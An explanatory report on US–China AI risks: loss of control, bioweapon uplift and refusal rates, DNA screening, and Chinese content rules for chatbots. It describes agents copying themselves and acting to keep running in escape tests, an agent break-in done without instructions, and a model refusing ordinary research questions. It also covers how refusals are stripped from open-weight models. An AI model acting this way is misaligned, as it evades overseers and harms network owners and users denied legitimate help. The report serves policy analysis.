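The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tests models for several of the behaviours on TC260's lists. Its technical report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) covers deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. The researchers examine whether a model's dishonesty on one subject can spread to others. Their work on AI research covers "mis-evolution", in which an agent changes for the worse as it adds to its own memory and tools. They also observe how agents behave in online communities such as Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

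To test for self-replication, the laboratory sets up escape scenarios and looks for signs that a model is spreading across computing resources or acting to keep itself running. Such a test can reveal an ability before a model uses it outside the laboratory. But a model that copies itself in a test might not do so without being told to, and might not last long once its operators respond. The July break-in is better evidence of what agents do without instructions, while the tests are more useful for judging how hard future agents might be to stop.

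This research reaches Chinese officials. Wang Yingchun, who works at the same laboratory, wrote in a commentary on the internet regulator's website that version 2.0 of the framework was meant to protect humanity's long-term survival as well as national security and social stability. Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, also named its attention to existential risk as one of the main changes in that version. Even so, Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China was behind the United States in testing for frontier AI risks.

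Some of this thinking has also appeared at the Central Party School, which trains senior Communist Party officials. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (2025), Weng Chunlu, a doctoral researcher there, compares a possible AI disaster to the Chernobyl nuclear accident and calls for safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems. The article shows that a researcher can discuss catastrophic AI accidents inside a Party institution, though a student's article does not set Party policy.

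### Washington's less settled view

The closest American counterpart to China's framework is the AI Risk Management Framework from the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It is also voluntary, and its practical safety measures include the ability to shut down or modify a system. The National Law Review argues that most such frameworks assume that a person can observe a system, evaluate it and intervene. The July agents cast doubt on that assumption, because OpenAI learned of the attack so late.

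American officials have been less willing than Chinese ones to support international study of the problem. In February 2026, the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to approve the scientific panel that later examined the Hugging Face case, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). China voted in favour, while the United States and Paraguay voted against. The US vote was not a denial that AI could escape control.

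Bessent has come closest to stating a shared concern on the administration's behalf. In September he told Axios that the United States was open to talks with China on "avoiding shared risks" and that it remained the leader in AI (Curi and Caputo, *Scoop*, 2026). He later named agents that no one can control as a possible subject for the talks. Bessent is senior enough for Beijing to take this seriously. But he runs the Treasury, and his remarks do not explain how the administration thinks such a loss of control would happen or how serious it might become.

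Trump's own position is less clear. He agreed to the incident channel in September, but in Shenzhen two months later he played down the technology's dangers in public. In private there, according to Bessent, he accepted human involvement in military decisions. Trump probably sees a need to manage particular accidents and military uses, but not to hold American companies back because of loss of control.

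Most people who do make that argument work in the industry. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that progress "should be slower". Others in the industry disagree. Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that engineering could make AI safer and that regulation could not solve every risk, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wanted each company to decide what pace safety required. Both put less weight on government action, though neither argument rules out that systems can fail.

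### How closely the fears match

Experts in the two countries agree more about AI risks than their leaders do. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, a safety research group in Beijing and Singapore, said that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ over how to frame and rank them, according to CNA's version of the Reuters article. The same article describes Chinese policymakers as treating AI as a powerful technology that standards, regulation and state oversight can control. That view is compatible with the extreme scenarios in TC260's framework, because an official can think a disaster is possible and still expect the state to prevent it.

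China's top leader, Xi Jinping, endorses human control of AI in general terms, while officials and experts below him describe how it could be lost. In the United States, company researchers give the most frightening forecasts, a cabinet secretary speaks of uncontrollable agents, and the president is mostly optimistic. Xi's statements therefore carry more authority than any comparable American statement, but they commit him to little, because almost nobody argues that AI should escape human control.

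Beijing disputes the Americans' proposed remedy and their motives for some of the warnings, but it does not deny the danger of losing control of AI. In September China Daily called three American AI executives' proposals to slow development a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, and Global Times compared Anthropic's proposal to a "Cold War playbook". Yet Global Times also argued that excluding China from AI innovation would increase the risk of losing control. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun likewise criticised "fearmongering" on 14 September and the next day called for safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control".

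*중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a commentary in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews, argues that Americans fear AI escaping people, while China fears AI escaping the order of state and society. This is partly right, because version 3.0 also covers threats to ideology, and the Party would hardly consider an AI safely under control if people were using it against the Party's wishes. But the contrast is overstated, because a model that deceives its evaluators or breaks into an outside network has escaped its human operators in any political system, and TC260 lists both behaviours.

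The two governments' concerns overlap most on AI agents that break into other people's computer systems. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express that such agents were among the most practical subjects for the talks to start with. Both governments can imagine being the victim, and they can want fewer break-ins without accepting a forecast about human extinction.

The two governments may not fear the same thing. On 13 September China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. Those risks could come from an American agent that nobody controls or from a model that follows an American operator's orders. Better control over American AI would remove the first danger but might make the second worse.

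## Do both want to keep AI-assisted bioweapons out of rogue hands?

Both governments would want to stop a terrorist group from starting an epidemic. Because such a group works for neither of them, it raises less suspicion between them than an American AI agent breaking into a Chinese network, where Beijing has to consider whether someone ordered the break-in. American and Chinese experts agree on the terrorist threat more easily than on most AI risks. But the evidence on how much AI would help such a group is mixed, and most proposals for cooperation don't cover the hardest question, which is what to do about capable models that anyone can download.

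### Why an epidemic would be a common danger

Suppose a small sect released a contagious disease in Chicago. Travellers might carry it to Shanghai before doctors in either city recognised it, and people in China would die even if the sect had no interest in harming China. Americans would be just as exposed to a release in Shanghai. A government would gain little from releasing such a disease because it could not keep it away from its own people.

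Governments usually discourage attacks by threatening to retaliate. That can work against a state, which has cities, armed forces and leaders to lose, but it works badly against a dozen people who expect to die anyway or whom nobody can identify. Governments therefore have to keep such people from getting the means to attack, and neither the United States nor China can do this alone if the means are available in the other country.

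The two countries also have a political reason to cooperate, since neither loses any strategic advantage by denying a terrorist help with a pathogen. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue, Zheng Lefeng argues that the two countries could limit what third parties can do without restraining each other's AI development. Qi Haotian, another Chinese contributor, writes that preventing this kind of harm is not a concession to a rival.

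Other Chinese scholars have also raised the subject in connection with the new talks. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre CISS, wrote on the eve of the May summit that the most pressing AI risks, such as the spread of cyber and biological attack capabilities to non-state actors, cross borders, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue*. An article published by CISS suggests three headings for the AI dialogue: misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions and wider effects on society. These are experts' views, not official policy, but they match concerns already in China's AI Safety Governance Framework and in Bessent's September list of subjects for the talks.

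### How much does AI help a novice?

The urgency of the problem depends on biological uplift, and the best direct evidence comes from a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

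The participants worked alone, using a harmless virus, on five tasks that together resemble how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the procedures. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which participants had used AI.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, against five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person could easily be chance. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent), and they succeeded about six days sooner. The gap in success rates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. The models often gave wrong answers on the DNA assembly task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

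Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 in 100 novices could complete a task unaided, about 14 could with AI, but the real figure might be anywhere from 7 to 26. AI might therefore hinder novices or more than double their chances, so officials could cite the result either as reassurance or as support for new restrictions.

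The AI group also got further before failing, leading at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. That matters because a determined group would not have to stop after eight weeks.

The trial was too small given how few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the much lower rates they observed, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial was also easier than a real attempt in two respects. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and materials, which a rogue group would have to obtain for itself, and they let participants do the tasks separately instead of joining them into one project.

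However, the models dated from mid-2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5 was available to participants only for about the last two weeks of the study. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do, because both the models and people's skill in using them are improving.

Developers are more worried, partly because their tests measure the model's own performance, and a model can do very well on such tests without making a novice competent. OpenAI treats GPT-5 as "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its safety framework, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). OpenAI's tests include long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat and problems in troubleshooting laboratory work. Its earlier model o3 outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions in their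 own specialities, according to *RefusalBench* by Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026). The AI group in Cambridge had o3 from the first day but completed the core tasks no more often than the others.

Government testing in 2026 gives more reason to think the trial is out of date. The American testing centre CAISI judged in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. So anyone can now download a model roughly equal to one that came out after the trial ended. But CAISI's biology test measures whether a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, not whether the answers are correct, so it cannot show how much the model would help a novice. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers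 an even stronger Chinese model, includes no biology results.

The trial makes it hard to claim that chatbots had already enabled beginners to make viruses by the summer of 2025. It is much weaker evidence about what a trained biologist could do with a 2026 model. Given that uncertainty, both governments could reasonably take precautions, because they could not undo the release of a contagious disease.

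### How American and Chinese models respond

Nobody knows exactly how much help is dangerous, so developers train their models to refuse certain requests. In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) describe Chinese open models as riskier than American ones. They cite an evaluation in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help making bioweapons less reliably than US models did.

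CAISI found a similar pattern with GLM-5.2, which answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models in the test. SaferAI, a non-profit, found that the same model refused none of its dual-use biology tasks, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The difference may come from how each team phrased its requests. In CAISI's cyber tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions but none of the practical hacking exercises, so it may also be more likely to help with biology requests that look like ordinary research.

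A study by Weidener and colleagues at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence complicates the national comparison. They wrote 15 biological requests that models should refuse and submitted each one five times to each of 19 models.

| Model | Developer's country | Share of dangerous requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | United States | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | United States | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | China | 100% |
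| GLM-5 | China | 73% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | China | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | United States | 11% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | United States | 9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | China | 1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | France | 1% |

Seven of the 12 American models refused at least 95 per cent of the requests, but only one of the six Chinese models did. The American models did better overall, but refusal rates varied widely within each country, so an American who wanted a compliant model might not need a Chinese one.

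Weidener and colleagues conclude that the company behind a model predicts its refusals and the company's country does not. But their statistical comparison of countries used only harmless requests, so it tests whether one country's models are more overcautious about ordinary science, not whether they are more willing to help with weapons. Kimi K2.6's perfect score is also less impressive than it looks, because the model refused about 95 per cent of a separate set of 141 research questions, a third of which were harmless. It seems to refuse almost any question about protein design.

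Much of the apparent gap between countries may be a gap between closed and open models. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of 52 models with 542 questions written by specialists. The most cautious closed model refused almost all of the dangerous questions, while no open-weight model refused even half. Kimi K2.6 looks like an exception in the test by Weidener's team, but that test used different questions, and the team reached the model through an online service where a host could add its own filters.

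A company that keeps its model on its own servers can also fix weak safeguards later. SecureBio found that refusals by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose by almost 30 per cent over about three months, after Google added filtering to its service. Moonshot could add such filtering only for customers who use Kimi through its website.

### One permissive model is enough

Strict rules for nine capable models achieve very little if an attacker can get help from a tenth. If the attacker can download that model, it makes no difference which country it comes from. Kyle Chan, in his contribution to the Brookings essays, calls this search for the least restrictive system "safety arbitrage".

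Training Chinese open models to refuse as often as Claude does would not be enough. CAISI points out that people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its refusals, however well it scores in tests. Better refusals would still stop casual users, who might be the most likely to act on impulse, but a competent group could remove them with little effort.

Such a group would care about how capable a model is and whether its developer has released the weights. SecureBio estimates that closed models lead open ones by only about four months. If the next open model is permissive, an American frontier model's safeguards may protect the public from that model's abilities for roughly that long. Four months could be useful if companies and health officials spent them preparing, but it is a short time to build any other defence.

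Each country's safety depends partly on the models the other releases. Meta's Llama 3.3, an American open-weight model, refused only one of 75 dangerous requests in Weidener's test. Someone in Wuhan could run it out of reach of Chinese censors and safety officials, just as someone in Ohio could run DeepSeek. Beijing therefore has reason to care about American releases, even if Chinese models currently attract more criticism.

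This argument assumes that a model's advice is what an attacker lacks. If novices mainly fail because they cannot do the laboratory work, as the Cambridge trial suggests, one permissive model adds less danger. It would matter more to people who already have the practical skills but lack some knowledge.

### A protocol to keep models from rogue actors

In May, Bessent proposed that the two countries set up a protocol of best practices for keeping non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models, according to the Reuters report *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). The immediate worry was that criminals would use Anthropic's Claude Mythos to attack banks. The same protocol could cover a terrorist seeking help with a pathogen, since a company has to recognise and block a dangerous user in either case.

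The way Bessent presented the idea made it harder for Beijing to accept. He told CNBC that he did not think China would be having these talks if it were ahead, and that the United States would put its own best practices and values into the effort and then "roll those out to the world". Chinese regulators might adopt many of the same precautions, but they would not want to tell their companies that the rules expressed American values. When the two governments announced the AI dialogue in September, neither mentioned a protocol.

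The Brookings–Tsinghua essays are a more useful guide to what it might contain. They come from a Track II dialogue, in which participants do not speak for their governments. Brookings and CISS have run the dialogue since October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

Chan makes three proposals in the essays:

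- common guidelines on what models should refuse to do in biology, chemistry and cyber operations
- exchanges of information about people who have tried to misuse models, including their prompts and patterns of behaviour
- emergency lines for working out who is behind an attack, since a rogue group might try to make it look like the work of the other country

The Chinese contributors broadly agree with him. Qi wants to start small: each country would adopt basic safeguards for AI answers to chemical and biological questions, and regulators would hold limited technical exchanges. He would judge risks by their setting as well as by a model's abilities, because a design tool is most dangerous where laboratory oversight is weak and materials cross borders easily. Zheng doubts that two countries can do enough alone. Nuclear technology was scarce and governments controlled the key materials, but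 AI is cheap, commercial and easy to copy, so attackers can go to whichever country regulates it least. Zheng therefore wants to extend any bilateral understanding through the United Nations.

How to handle open-weight models remains unsettled. Guidelines on refusals mainly affect models that stay on a company's servers. Companies can share suspicious prompts only if they see them, and Moonshot does not see what someone types into a copy of Kimi running on a private machine. Qi also warns against broad limits on the spread of AI capabilities, which he thinks would hurt poorer countries.

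Some American advocates of talks would deliberately leave out open-source policy. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), for example, proposes a modest exchange of technical practices that covers weapons misuse but excludes open-source policy and export controls. Leaving out open-source policy is sensible if the first aim is to keep the talks going, but it would limit them to the models that are already easiest to protect.

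### Screening DNA orders

Someone who gets dangerous advice from an AI model still needs physical materials, and governments can intervene at that stage whichever model gave the advice. Many laboratories buy custom-made DNA from commercial suppliers. These suppliers can screen orders by checking the DNA sequence and the customer's identity before filling them.

American screening policy developed through a series of reactions to events, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). One early event was the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002, after which companies began taking their own steps. The federal government later wrote a screening framework, but its status has been uncertain since an executive order in May 2025 called for a revised or new version within 90 days. The deadline passed that August without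 one, according to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*. The same article warns that rules have not kept up with benchtop machines, which let a laboratory print its own DNA instead of ordering it.

Makers of these machines have more to do under the framework than under California's law, including checking customers, reporting worrying orders and, from October 2026, screening sequences, according to Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Key Policies*. Some members of Congress want to make screening compulsory. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, introduced by the Republican senator Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would cover every supplier that sells to American customers, including foreign ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects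 American biotech*. It would also require audits and adversarial testing, in which inspectors might place suspicious orders to see whether a supplier catches them.

China's position is harder to judge. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) names the United States, the European Union, New Zealand and the United Kingdom among the places where screening has become central to biosecurity policy. China is not on the list, but the list only gives examples, so this does not prove that Chinese suppliers fail to screen.

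Weak screening in one country undermines strict screening in another, much as a permissive model does. In The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, a supporter of a national American standard objects that customers could easily get around a patchwork of state rules. A patchwork of national rules has the same problem, because a customer rejected by an American company might try a Chinese one. But screening is easier to tighten than the release of AI models, since a supplier can start refusing orders it used to fill. Screening also requires very little of either country's AI companies, so a common screening standard looks like a better first agreement on rogue bioweapons than a common rule for models.

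Washington and Beijing would not need a new treaty to justify rules on screening synthetic DNA orders. Both belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans states from developing or holding biological weapons. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026) argues that the convention and related rules already cover synthetic DNA and oblige member states to control it, and that they should do so by screening orders. Either government could accept this argument and write its own rules without waiting for the other.

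### Distrust between the two states

The convention does much less to ease the two governments' suspicions of each other. American officials have questioned whether China's military biology research complies with it. Chinese officials have made similar complaints about American laboratories abroad and demanded inspections of Fort Detrick, a US Army research base in Maryland. Inspectors could test some of these claims, but the convention has no system for verifying that members comply. Michael O'Hanlon, an American contributor to the Brookings essays, explains that such a system is hard to design because laboratories and computers lack the large, distinctive sites that make nuclear arms control easier.

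Both governments fear terrorists, but that does not remove these suspicions, and a rogue attack could make them worse. If an unfamiliar disease appeared near a Chinese military base and American intelligence had evidence against a terrorist group, Washington could send that evidence to Beijing within hours. But Chinese officials who already suspected a secret American programme might read the message as a cover story. Chan's emergency line would be most useful in such a case, but that is also when officials would find it hardest to trust. Suspicion would also limit technical exchanges, because material for testing AI models for dangerous biological abilities could be dangerous to share.

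Companies can screen DNA orders and block suspicious users whether or not the two governments settle these accusations. Each government can check its own companies without letting foreign inspectors into a military laboratory.

### Why China values open weights

Open-weight releases have brought Chinese companies customers and prestige. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and within a day it had overtaken Anthropic's best model on a well-known coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). The next day Xi urged an audience in Shanghai to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". Chinese models have become increasingly popular with American businesses, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE.

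Beijing can also present open models as help for countries that cannot build their own, which supports its argument that AI governance should not exclude developing countries. Agreeing with Washington to restrict such releases would damage that argument and weaken some of China's most successful AI companies. Most of the leading American companies would have little to change because they already keep their best models closed, so Chinese officials could see a biosecurity rule as a way to protect American market share.

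Washington has not clearly asked for such a rule. Bessent said in July that the administration supports open-source models, and he threatened sanctions only over the theft of American technology. That weakens the suspicion that the United States wants to end open releases, but it also means neither government is pressing the other about open models, whose safeguards are the easiest to remove.

Chinese developers sometimes delay releasing a model's weights for safety reasons. Z.ai did so with GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking abilities, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A temporary delay over cyber risk is very different from a policy on biological weapons. But it suggests that asking developers in both countries to test a model's biological abilities before publishing its weights, while they can still decide to wait, would be more acceptable than asking them to give up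 open weights.

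## Why does the Communist Party see AI as a threat to its rule?

The Chinese Communist Party treats a challenge to its own rule as a danger to the whole country. This makes political unrest different from a contagious disease, which would threaten Americans and Chinese in much the same way. If a Chinese chatbot argued for multi-party elections, regulators could count the answer as a safety failure, however accurate or polite it was.

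Officials and analysts have described several ways AI could weaken the Party, including mass unemployment and chatbots that give forbidden answers. Some of these concerns appear in Chinese regulations, while others are inferences by foreign analysts or Chinese scholars about what must trouble the leadership. American negotiators would need to distinguish the two, because Beijing is more likely to insist on a concern it has already written into its regulations.

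### Political security

Political security is part of "holistic national security", a doctrine Xi introduced in 2014 that extends national security beyond armies and borders to fields such as the economy, culture and technology. In May 2025 China published its first white paper on national security. The official summary calls the people's security the "ultimate goal", political security the "fundamental task" and national interests the "guiding principle" (Fan, 2025, *China releases first white paper on national security*).

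The people come first in this formula, but the Party holds that only its leadership can keep them safe and prosperous, so protecting everyone else requires protecting the Party. American officials, at least in principle, distinguish the security of the country from that of the party in office.

The doctrine explains why Chinese officials look for political danger in a new technology, but it doesn't show which dangers they have found. According to *Sources of instability* (von Sydow, 2025), the white paper is specific about foreign threats and more ambiguous about domestic ones, but suggests an underlying worry that internal stability is under strain. This ambiguity is one reason outsiders have to infer so much about officials' concerns.

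Xi said in 2025 that AI brought "unprecedented risks", according to the Wall Street Journal report *Beijing Worries AI Threatens Party Rule* (Woo, 2025), but that phrase alone does not show that he meant risks to Party rule either. The report relies mainly on the government's actions. The government had made companies filter training data and test their chatbots, removed 960,000 pieces of AI-generated content in three months, and added AI to its national emergency plan alongside earthquakes and epidemics. The report also cites unnamed people familiar with official thinking, while the agencies responsible for AI did not respond to requests for comment.

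This is good evidence that Beijing wants to control the political content of AI products. The emergency plan is weaker evidence of fear for the regime, since officials might have added AI because of accidents or cyberattacks. The 960,000 deleted items covered everything officials considered illegal or harmful, so they may not all have been political.

### Chatbots that repeat forbidden ideas

Chinese censors have long blocked foreign websites and deleted posts. A chatbot is harder to police because it writes a new answer each time, usually in private. Two people who ask about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre may get different replies, and censors have no single page to take down.

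A model can pick up forbidden ideas from its training data. Censors already remove such ideas from the Chinese internet, but Chinese companies also train on foreign sites, including Wikipedia, to stay competitive. As Woo reports, the developers of ChatGLM, a leading Chinese model, wrote that companies sometimes filter out sensitive keywords and blacklisted pages. But filtering cannot remove every risk, because a model can combine permitted facts into a forbidden argument. A model trained on accounts of how courts restrain governments elsewhere and on Chinese reports of official corruption could suggest that China needs independent courts.

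This fear has the clearest basis in official texts of any about AI and Party rule. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, binding rules in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. Incitement to subvert state power is also the first of the 31 risks listed in the national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025).

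In August 2025 the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, also warned that false information, fabricated narratives and biased viewpoints in AI training data are a risk to national security, according to Zou (2025), in *Polluted data poses risk to AI safety, ministry says*. Some of that concern is ordinary quality control, since a medical chatbot trained on false claims could hurt patients in any country. But officials also decide which political narratives count as fabricated, so they can use the same warning to justify removing an accurate account of Tiananmen.

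Chinese scholars have described the political effects more openly. Zhang Yanhua and Xu Fan, of the China University of Mining and Technology, argue that AI could distance some users from mainstream ideology and weaken public identification with the political system. They attribute part of the problem to failures of gatekeeping and want humans to review what recommendation algorithms show the public. Their argument is theoretical, so it shows what Chinese academics consider plausible, but it doesn't show that chatbots have already made anyone less loyal to the Party.

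### Faked videos and mobilisation

The standard mainly targets services with "public opinion–shaping attributes or social mobilization capabilities". Mobilisation means getting many people to act together, online or in the street. Chinese regulators have used this wording for years, including for services unrelated to generative AI. It shows that they worry about how people might act on a message as well as whether they believe it.

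A realistic fake video of police beating an elderly farmer in a land dispute could draw crowds in several towns before officials showed that it was fake. Chinese rules require explicit, traceable labels on AI-generated text, images and video, which would help viewers discount the clip and help police find whoever made it. Woo says this traceability makes it easier to punish people who spread undesirable content. But the rules would do little against someone who made the video with an open-weight model on a private computer and left the labels off.

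Officials' rules therefore reflect their fear of mobilisation, but don't show how likely it is. They also don't clearly distinguish dangerous hoaxes from true but inconvenient information. The standard's list of risks includes "false and harmful information" and content that undermines social stability, and officials could apply the second category to a genuine video of police violence.

### Emotional dependence on chatbots

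On 15 July 2026 China brought in rules for AI services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating in order to provide continuing emotional interaction. These include virtual friends and romantic partners. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's guide to the measures, lists their main requirements:

- Providers must not encourage addiction, damage users' real relationships or manipulate them emotionally into harmful decisions.
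- They must not offer virtual partners or family members to minors.
- They must remind users of how long they have been talking after every two consecutive hours, if the users show signs of dependence.
- If someone appears to be at risk of suicide, they must intervene and contact that person's guardian or emergency contact.

A provider has to submit a safety assessment before launch and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Fines are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when a violation has harmed someone's life or health. For a successful company, the authorities' power to stop a service is probably a bigger threat than the fines.

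Someone who talks to a virtual friend every night might take its opinions more seriously than a newspaper's, and a provider with millions of such users could influence their political views without publishing a political article. The rules ban subversive content, separatism and "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of the past that contradict its own. Protecting national security is also one of their stated purposes, according to a translation by the law firm City-Yuwa.

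But similar political bans appear across Chinese internet regulation, and most of the new requirements deal with addiction, children and mental health. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) describes emotional dependence as a growing risk alongside cybersecurity and information security. When the draft came out in December 2025, the Carnegie Endowment saw it as a significant move beyond content control towards wider social harms. Carnegie's Matt Sheehan told the Wall Street Journal that some people in the system cared deeply about AI's social effects, especially on children.

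Emotional dependence is therefore an official concern. But the claim that Beijing regulates it mainly to protect Party rule is a fairly weak inference, because a government with no fear of losing power could have written most of these rules.

### Job losses and unrest

If AI replaced large numbers of office workers within a few years, many urban families would lose income and young graduates would struggle to find jobs. The Party has long justified its rule partly by pointing to rising living standards, so unemployment on that scale could damage its reputation more than a chatbot's answer about Tiananmen. Laid-off workers also share a grievance and often know one another, which makes protests easier to organise.

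Job losses from AI may be the largest long-run threat to stability, but the content rules cover them much less. None of the 31 risks in the national standard for chatbots concerns unemployment. The argument that lost jobs could lead to a political crisis comes mostly from analysts.

Job losses are also hard to address with a system built around content control. Regulators can order a company to change a chatbot's answer, but content controls can't restore a translator's lost job. Regulators could slow the adoption of AI in offices, which would protect some jobs but reduce the productivity gains that Beijing wants.

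### Foreign models and private companies

China blocks the leading Western chatbots, so most of its citizens use domestic ones. People increasingly use chatbots instead of search engines. Generative AI companies could become the main route to information, according to the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*. If an American company had that position in China, it would have some influence over how Chinese users learned about Taiwan or the Party's history, even if it didn't intend to.

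Public warnings from the Ministry of State Security have usually emphasised dangers other than a threat to Party rule. In November 2023 the ministry listed AI's national security risks, including data theft, cyberattacks, and economic and military risks, according to Akin Gump's *National Security Challenges Raised by Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Its later post *AI Transfer Stations*, about resellers that offer access to Chinese and foreign models, warned of weak protection and leaks of users' data. Such resellers could also undermine censorship by letting people in China use foreign chatbots, but the ministry did not stress this danger.

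Scholars again go further. In *Challenge and Response of the Large Language Model to National Security*, Mo (2024) discusses how language models affect "cultural security" and social stability, and calls for AI development that China can control itself. In *A Reshaped World?*, academics at Huaqiao University in southern China list control over information as an advantage of leading in AI. Both arguments support building strong Chinese models, because a ban on foreign chatbots would be harder to maintain if domestic ones were poor.

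Chinese companies could also become politically powerful, but none of these official texts identifies that as a danger of AI. The Party's behaviour suggests that it prefers to maintain close ties with successful developers. In January 2025 DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang, and the next month he attended a symposium chaired by Xi. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* discusses this official attention alongside DeepSeek's increasingly evasive answers to sensitive questions. The timing suggests the two may be connected, but stricter enforcement of existing rules could explain the change without any special pressure on Liang.

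AI companies helped write the national standard alongside a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. This arrangement gives officials technical advice and companies a chance to keep the requirements achievable.

### Getting a chatbot approved

A company that offers a text chatbot to the Chinese public is bound by the Interim Measures because its service is public. Regulators require it to register and test its model, and they can also inspect its training data and algorithms, the technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express. The national standard, in force since November 2025, sets out the tests in detail. It is formally only recommended, but officials use it to support registration, so a company that ignored it would be taking a large risk.

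Before the start-up collects data from a website, it has to check a random sample of the content. If more than 5 per cent of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that covers 29 of the standard's 31 risks, it must not use the site. After collecting the data, it repeats the check. A source can be a whole domain name, so a large website with a few forbidden pages could pass, and the company would remove those pages later. This would help to explain how Chinese developers can use a site like Wikipedia.

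If the start-up uses foreign data, it must combine them "reasonably" with domestic data, though the standard sets no ratio. The Chinese word for "foreign" also covers material from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. The company then filters all the data using keywords, software classifiers and human checks. Its keyword library must contain at least 10,000 entries, including at least 200 for each of the eight risks under "core socialist values".

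After training the model, the company tests its answers. The main thresholds are as follows.

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, by software | 10% of all data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable |
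| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The risky questions come from the bank of at least 2,000 that China Media Project described. Woo called this an "ideological test" and reported that specialised agencies had emerged to help companies pass it. The name is only partly right, because just three of the 31 risks are plainly about the political order: subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism or social instability. The company needs at least 50 questions on each risk, so political questions could make up as few as 150 of the 2,000, though a cautious company might add many more.

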